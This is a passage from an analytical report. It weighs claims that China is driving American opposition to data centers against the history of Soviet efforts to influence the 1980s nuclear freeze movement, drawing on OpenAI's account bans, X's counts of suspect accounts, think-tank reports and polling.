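Politicians then chose the half of the testimony they preferred. Edward Boland, the committee's Democratic chairman, announced that the hearings provided "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate" the freeze movement. Reagan's staff drew the opposite lesson. A talking point drafted for him in January, which is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983), quoted O'Malley on the KGB's instructions and left out what he said about the turnout. (A longer memorandum to the president included it.)

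In March 1983 the FBI gave Boland a fuller report, which described further Soviet efforts, such as cultivating American religious figures and collecting biographical details on activists who might be open to recruitment. The FBI again said the US Peace Council had played an important role in planning the march. But the bureau did not believe that the Soviets dominated the movement, or that they "directly control or manipulate" it.

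The Wall Street Journal's editors made a subtler argument in an editorial that the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library also holds. They accepted that nearly all the marchers were sincere and that the movement would have existed without the communists. But they were troubled to see no banners about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and plenty of criticism of Reagan. They suspected that communists had shifted the movement's attention, and the FBI said the US Peace Council had reportedly tried to do so.

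The missing banners are weak evidence that the attempt worked. Protesters usually address the government they can vote out, and Reagan's officials had given them reasons to protest. Lovely recalls that one defense official said everybody would survive a nuclear war "if there are enough shovels to go around". The movement's central demand also still applied to both countries, although the Soviet guests had shown little interest in it. Reagan was right that Moscow tried to influence the movement, but there was very little evidence for his claim that Moscow helped create it.

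A later accusation concerns nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had promoted the idea to stop NATO from deploying missiles in Western Europe. The claim rests mainly on his word, given many years later, and no known Soviet document confirms it. The theory also has a well-documented Western origin. Paul Crutzen and John Birks published calculations about the smoke in 1982, and a group of American scientists that included Carl Sagan published a climate model in late 1983, when the missiles were already arriving. The KGB may well have publicized this work because it was useful, but that would not make the physics wrong. Later researchers have tested the theory with much better climate models.

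### The accounts that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the best-documented Chinese attempt to influence the American argument about data centers. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it called the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. It thought the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, used software that hid their location, and asked ChatGPT to write comments in English that would appear to come from Americans they had invented.

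The comments blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. In one case the users took a regional newspaper's report on the price a grid operator pays for generating capacity and asked ChatGPT to turn it into a comic strip. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X next to links to real news stories. The same users tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, which suggests a contractor with several assignments. They also used ChatGPT to polish work reports, one of which described how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep spare accounts in case the platform closed some.

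OpenAI banned a second group that mainly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. These users asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi, and one called the accounts he ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood a website with coordinated comments. OpenAI could not identify their employer, though their vocabulary resembled that of China's police. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

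Almost nobody seems to have noticed these operations. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data center posts and put the tariff campaign in the lowest category on a scale of how far such operations spread. "The debate existed already," OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

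Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, doubted that a Chinese government serious about secretly shaping the debate would choose an American company's chatbot. That makes central direction of this campaign less likely. But OpenAI could see only people who used its product, so it would have missed a more careful team using a Chinese model on its own computers. Its finding of low reach applies only to the operators it caught.

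### X's count and the state media

In August, X said it had identified a much larger set of suspected Chinese accounts, about 200,000 in all. Roughly 200 of them were posting about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". These 200 wrote about strain on the grid and higher bills, and some shared cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

Axios ran the report under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which seems to overstate the campaign. By X's count, one in a thousand suspect accounts was posting about data centers, so whoever ran the network was mostly interested in other things. Axios didn't report how many people read the posts, so the count is evidence of an attempt at influence, but not of its effect.

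Alethea, a company that tracks disinformation, looked at openly published material instead. It counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, a small fraction of what those outlets published about AI. Much of the Chinese material praised China and seemed meant for readers at home. The clearest covert work came from a Russian group known as Storm-1516, which had invented two stories about data centers in Armenia.

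### The groups tied to Neville Roy Singham

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American think tank that promotes bitcoin, made a broader accusation in its reports on Neville Roy Singham, a rich American Marxist who lives in Shanghai. According to a 2023 New York Times investigation, organizations he funds closely follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on world affairs. His network moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023.

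The institute's first report, from May 2026, included a chart that connected Singham's groups, Chinese state media, European philanthropists and the two Chinese scholars on Bernie Sanders's panel. It called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". The blogger Andy Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, went through the chart and found that most of the connections came apart:

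- The report's figure of more than $2 billion in foreign money describes gifts by European donors to American climate and progressive groups, mostly over about ten years. Some of those groups later opposed data centers.
- The supposed link between one of those donors, the Oak Foundation, and Beijing included a $1 million grant in 2018 to make China's overseas infrastructure less polluting.
- Of 231 organizations that signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a halt to new data centers, Masley could tie two loosely to Singham's network.
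- Sanders introduced his bill 107 days after the letter. The institute took that speed as a sign of coordination, but three and a half months is not especially fast.

Singham's groups published nearly all of their attacks on American data centers after local opponents had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion.

The institute's second report, in June, is stronger. It tracks the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small American Marxist party, some of whose leaders are also executives of Singham's nonprofits. PSL members had joined 21 local campaigns against data centers in 14 states. The institute linked those campaigns to ten local moratoria, one permanent ban and four rejected or withdrawn projects, and valued the delayed or blocked investment at $23.6 billion. It also conceded that American opposition was "real and mostly homegrown".

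Masley found one place where the party clearly made a difference to a campaign it joined. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the PSL trained residents to canvass, collected 20,000 signatures on a petition and brought out large crowds, and the county executive paused permits for data centers. In DeForest, Wisconsin, by contrast, a residents' group led the fight and the PSL helped. The institute also counted a $3.6 billion project that Tucson rejected, but the developer moved it outside the city and is going ahead.

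Even the Maryland case is a doubtful example of Chinese influence. The institute did not show that Singham funds the PSL, which activists founded in 2004, well before he built his network. Nor did it show that anyone in Beijing told the PSL to oppose data centers. It did show that a party sympathetic to China can organize a successful petition in an American county, but any other party could have done the same.

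### From the reports to Congress

Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI and White House advisers in June, citing "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" by China, Russia and Iran and asking for a briefing. According to Masley, they relied mainly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and on another group's study of the European donors. Senator Cotton also asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter mentions the $2 billion from European donors so close to his claim that the Communist Party led a network of foreign actors that a hurried reader could easily take it for Chinese money.

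Asking for an investigation is reasonable when there are signs of attempted covert influence, but the investor Kevin O'Leary accused specific people. After Utah residents objected to his plan for a huge data center, he claimed to have found "two cells" working for the Chinese government, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). One of the accused, the political consultant Gabi Finlayson, said her firm was "as confused as anybody". On 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China funded the people and organizations he had named. Most of them sued him for defamation.

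Those making or publicizing these accusations usually had something to gain. OpenAI needs data centers, and one of the campaigns it exposed had attacked OpenAI. X belongs to Elon Musk, who is building data centers for his AI company. Bitcoin miners also run buildings full of computers that use a lot of power, so a think tank that advocates for bitcoin has reason to dislike local bans. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that industry groups blamed China and other countries for many automated posts while the industry was struggling to get its projects approved.

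Some of the findings are credible because they run against these interests. OpenAI said hardly anyone read the posts, though a successful campaign would have made a better story for it. The Bitcoin Policy Institute admitted that the opposition is mostly homegrown.

### What Americans thought anyway

Opposition to data centers is far larger than any of these operations.

| Poll | Date | Opposed to a local data center | In favor |
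|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| University of Pennsylvania | February–March 2026 | 49% | Not reported |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | Not reported |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% | 21% |
| Harvard/MIT | Reported June 2026 | 32% | 40% |
| University of Pennsylvania | August 2026 | 61% | Not reported |

The Harvard/MIT result differs from the others, and the pollsters may have worded their questions differently. The other polls point to a large increase in opposition within a year. Opposition also crosses party lines. Fortune (2026) reported that Gallup found 75% of Democrats and about 63% of Republicans opposed data center construction. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant and former Twitter executive, told Axios that if the governors of Texas and New York could agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop".

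The University of Pennsylvania's figure rose by 12 percentage points in about six months, equivalent to roughly 32 million adults. To cause that rise, each of the 200 fake accounts on X would have had to change the minds of about 160,000 people, but the operators OpenAI identified struggled to get anyone to reply.

Masley thinks Americans oppose data centers because they dislike large, unfamiliar buildings that use a lot of power and belong to billionaires, and because American newspapers gave them alarming figures to repeat. He thinks the opponents are mostly wrong, so he has no obvious reason to defend them. But he says he is no expert on foreign influence and admits part of his case is intuition. The most effective Chinese operations might be the ones nobody has found. Still, specialists are skeptical too. Linvill's team at Clemson has said "We haven't found much", and the experts in WIRED's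 *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

| Case | Attempt | Reach | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and the freeze | Well documented | Front groups helped plan the New York march | Did not account for the turnout, in O'Malley's judgment |
| ChatGPT accounts on data centers | Likely, for provincial governments | Very small | None found |
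| X's 200 accounts | Suspected | Not reported | None shown |
| PSL campaigns | No proof of Chinese direction | 21 local campaigns | Probably helped pause permits in one county |

Neither OpenAI nor Masley mentions the freeze, so the comparison is this report's own. It suggests that Moscow was more involved in the freeze movement in 1982 than China has yet been proved to be in the data center protests in 2026. The KGB had officers, money and a friendly political party in the United States, but the FBI did not think Moscow controlled the movement.

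### Electricity bills and the fear of catastrophe

Little in the posts' content supports critics who treat the fake accounts and China's safety diplomacy as parts of one plan. The data center accounts complained about household bills, including in a comic strip about the price of electricity. None of the posts OpenAI described warned that AI might escape human control, so we can learn almost nothing from them about whether Xi fears that outcome.

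If OpenAI is right about the clients, people working for Chinese local governments wanted American data centers to be less popular. This would modestly support the idea that parts of the Chinese state would like to slow the United States down. It would also count against Beijing's October 2023 statement opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, because the operation came afterward. Beijing could answer that a provincial contractor acted without its knowledge, and OpenAI has no evidence that the central government gave the order.

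A government can also exploit a fear it shares. The FBI had good evidence that Moscow tried to influence the freeze movement, but Soviet leaders also feared nuclear war, as the KGB chief's secret letter of 1984 shows.

The claim that China's warnings about AI are a tactic would be much stronger if investigators found fake American accounts posting warnings of human extinction, or an instruction from Beijing that tied such posts to its diplomats' speeches.

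### The freeze as a model for AI campaigners

Activists who want to stop the AI race have begun to study the freeze. Garrison Lovely, writing in The Nation in September 2026, admires how simple Forsberg's demand was. Anyone could understand it, so the public could join an argument that specialists had dominated. The demand also united people who agreed on little else, including retired admirals, labor unions, Hollywood celebrities and Catholic bishops. Lovely thinks the campaign shows that opponents of the AI companies do not need to invent a new kind of movement.

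Noah Rothman (2026) thinks supporters of a campaign to freeze AI development have picked a bad example in the nuclear freeze. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in National Review on 1 December after news of the campaign, he calls them the "most dogmatic" opponents of the technology. He repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's judgment that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

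The evidence on the nuclear freeze movement's influence is mixed. The freeze never became policy. The House passed a nonbinding resolution in May 1983, but American missiles reached Europe that November, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. Yet he and Gorbachev later signed a treaty to destroy those missiles, and historians still argue about how much credit the protesters deserve.

Reagan's strategic objection was that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead and weaken his case for arms reductions, though many experts at the time saw rough parity. The United States is now ahead in AI, so by the same reasoning an AI freeze would preserve an American lead.

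Forsberg insisted on a freeze that bound both the United States and the Soviet Union, and thought most people avoided campaigns for "unilateral measures". Sanders's proposed halt to data center construction, by contrast, would apply only in the United States. Campaigners who followed Forsberg's model would have to ask for limits on China as well, which would make it harder to accuse them of doing Beijing's work.
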